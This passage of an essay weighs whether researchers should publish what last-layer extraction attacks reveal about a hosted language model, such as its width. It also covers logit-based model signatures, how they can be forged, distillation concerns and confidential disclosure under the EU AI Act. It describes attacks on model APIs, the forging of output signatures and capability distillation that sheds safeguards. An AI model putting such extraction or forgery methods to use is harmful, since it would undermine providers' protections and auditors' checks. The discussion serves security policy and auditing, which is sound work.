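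Finlayson and colleagues tried this on Pythia-70M, a small open model whose developers saved many versions during training. An output from the version saved at step 120,000 fitted that version but not the versions saved just before and after it, or any of the other models they tried. The test needs no knowledge of the prompt, so an auditor could use it to catch a company that sells an open model in breach of a non-commercial licence and disguises it with a hidden prompt. A match is strong evidence of which model the company is using, but a dishonest company could avoid a match by fine-tuning the model slightly, so a mismatch proves little.

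This signature is also easy to fake. Anyone who has collected enough of a model's outputs can add them together in new proportions to get a list of logits that passes the test, although the model never produced it. Finlayson and colleagues later proposed a signature that is harder to forge, based on the ellipse on which a model's outputs lie. Someone who knows the ellipse can easily check a new output against it, but extracting a large model's ellipse through an API is impractical.

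*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) points out that Finlayson and colleagues showed that the ellipse is hard to recover, but not that a forger must recover it to fake a single output. The same paper proposes a signature based on the order in which a model ranks its tokens. Any change to the weights changes this signature completely, so it is useful for detecting silent updates but not for recognising a model that has had a little more training. It is still not known whether someone can fake individual outputs under either signature.

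These uses are a good reason to publish the method, but they add little to the case for publishing a width. A customer who wants to detect a silent update compares two sets of measurements and doesn't need the provider's official figure. If the width changed between January and March, the customer would see it in the data. The customer does need an API that reveals enough logits, so restrictions on logprobs and logit bias hinder auditors far more than replacing two figures in a table with asterisks.

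Auditing is the most persuasive part of Finlayson and colleagues' case for leaving the APIs unchanged, but it depends on customers carrying out the audits, and each audit needs thousands of full lists of logits. Most customers would never do this, although a university group or a consumer organisation could do it and publish the result.

### Arguments for openness and the providers' replies

Security engineers often cite the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns its design, so that only the key has to stay secret. An army can replace a stolen key overnight, while replacing a whole system takes years.

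Kerckhoffs's principle says that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. For a hosted model, the weights are the closest thing to a key. By this principle, a provider should design its API so that someone who knows the model's architecture and every published extraction method still can't obtain the weights. Relying on the secrecy of the model's width is particularly unwise, since the width is easy to guess and hard to change.

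Kerckhoffs's principle is about what designers should assume about an enemy, and it doesn't oblige anyone to publish. Cryptographers publish their ciphers mostly so that other experts will look for mistakes, but a figure such as a model's size has no mistakes for them to find. Kerckhoffs was also concerned with secrets that protect something else, whereas a provider keeps its model's size secret partly for its own sake, like a profit margin. The principle therefore strongly supports publishing extraction methods but has little bearing on the figures they reveal.

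In their impact statement, Carlini and colleagues also argue for publishing because the vulnerability exists "whether or not we report on it" and malicious people are likely to find it too, especially when it's as simple as this one. They add that documenting it early lets developers protect future systems. This is a convincing reason to publish the method, which a second team did find, but not to publish a model's width.

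Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined the general question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They warned AI researchers against simply adopting the norms of software security, where disclosure often favours defenders because a vendor can write a patch and send it to everyone. In their analysis, whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends on how likely attackers were to find the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, whether defenders have an effective solution, and how easily that solution can be spread.

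The last-layer attack does well by these standards. Attackers could have found it themselves, the providers had the skill to understand it, and each could partially protect all its customers with one change to its API, though the attack remained possible at a higher price. Distillation techniques do worse because providers can't simply patch them, so a detailed guide would help copiers for longer.

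The providers' public arguments are mostly about capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that a distilled model can inherit dangerous skills without the safeguards that keep the original from misusing them. OpenAI adds that a student model trained on harmless coding and defensive security work may learn skills that also apply to attacks. Anthropic's main example is GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai). According to The Tribune, Anthropic says Zhipu built it with cyber skills extracted from leading American models, and a US government centre judged it the most capable open model for cyberattacks so far. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported that Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

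This serious concern justifies protecting reasoning traces, but not withholding a model's width. Someone could build GLM-5.3 from Claude's answers without knowing anything about Claude's architecture, and would gain almost nothing from the architecture alone.

A provider has a better legal reason for secrecy, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, points out that ordinary model outputs are therefore hard to claim as trade secrets, since anyone with an account can get them. It suggests the case would be different for full private reasoning chains or complete token probabilities. A company that lets researchers publish the size of its current model would lose any trade secret claim to that fact, and a competitor's lawyers might cite the decision in a dispute over other secrets.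 A provider can therefore have good reason to ask researchers to withhold the number even if it thinks the number itself is harmless.

Another reason to withhold a model's exact dimensions is that someone may yet find an attack that needs them, and researchers can't make them secret again once they're published. When readers would gain little from the numbers, even a small, speculative risk can justify delaying publication, provided the delay has an end.

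The same reasoning doesn't extend to everything a provider would like to hide, because publishing some findings has much larger benefits. Examples are a flaw that exposes customers' prompts and evidence that a provider has swapped one model for another. A researcher who agrees to withhold a model's width should make sure the agreement doesn't also cover such findings.

### Telling regulators in confidence

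AI providers have recently become less open with the public. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, includes size and architecture among the facts that developers should publish. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM, which publishes the weights of its main models, scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute, and how their models are used and what effects they have after release. Architecture is therefore one of several gaps in disclosure, and probably not the most important one to the public.

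A provider can also give such facts to a regulator without publishing them. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. The documentation must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, as well as design specifications, which would naturally cover the width. Officials who receive the documents must protect trade secrets. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk.

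These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A regulator has a practical use for these numbers. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and so carries extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For an ordinary dense model, a common estimate is:

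training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the parameters to 200 billion raises the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. In a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation uses only the parameters each token passes through, so the regulator needs to know the architecture as well as the total size.

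The Act also requires providers to give companies that build products on their models some documentation, which again includes architecture and number of parameters but allows for the protection of trade secrets. On the standard form in the Commission's code of practice, providers report the parameter count to two significant figures for the AI Office and can give other recipients a broad size band. A customer can use a range such as 100 to 500 billion parameters for planning, and a competitor learns little more from it than it could from Li's test.

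This arrangement meets most reasonable demands on both sides. The public gets an authority that can check whether a model falls under the stricter rules, and the provider can keep the exact figure secret from competitors. In the 2024 case, withholding the GPT-3.5 widths from readers would have been easier for Carlini and colleagues to justify if a regulator had been entitled to ask for them.

One weakness is that the AI Office receives the main documents only if it asks, and customers can't see whether it has. A regulator that holds the designs of every leading model also becomes an attractive target for spies. And a declared parameter count doesn't help a customer find out which model answered a particular query, because the form describes only the model the provider says it offers.

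Extraction research could help the Commission check some of what a provider documents. The Commission can demand access to a model through its API when it evaluates whether a provider has complied. With full lists of logits, its experts could measure the model's width and compare it with the documents, much as OpenAI compared the researchers' results with its own records in 2024. A mismatch would show that either the documents or the served model was wrong. The provider could also give an auditor the ellipse that identifies its model, so that the auditor could check disputed outputs. Because the ellipse determines the projection matrix up to a rotation, it would reveal nearly everything about the last layer, and the auditor would have to guard it as carefully as the provider does.
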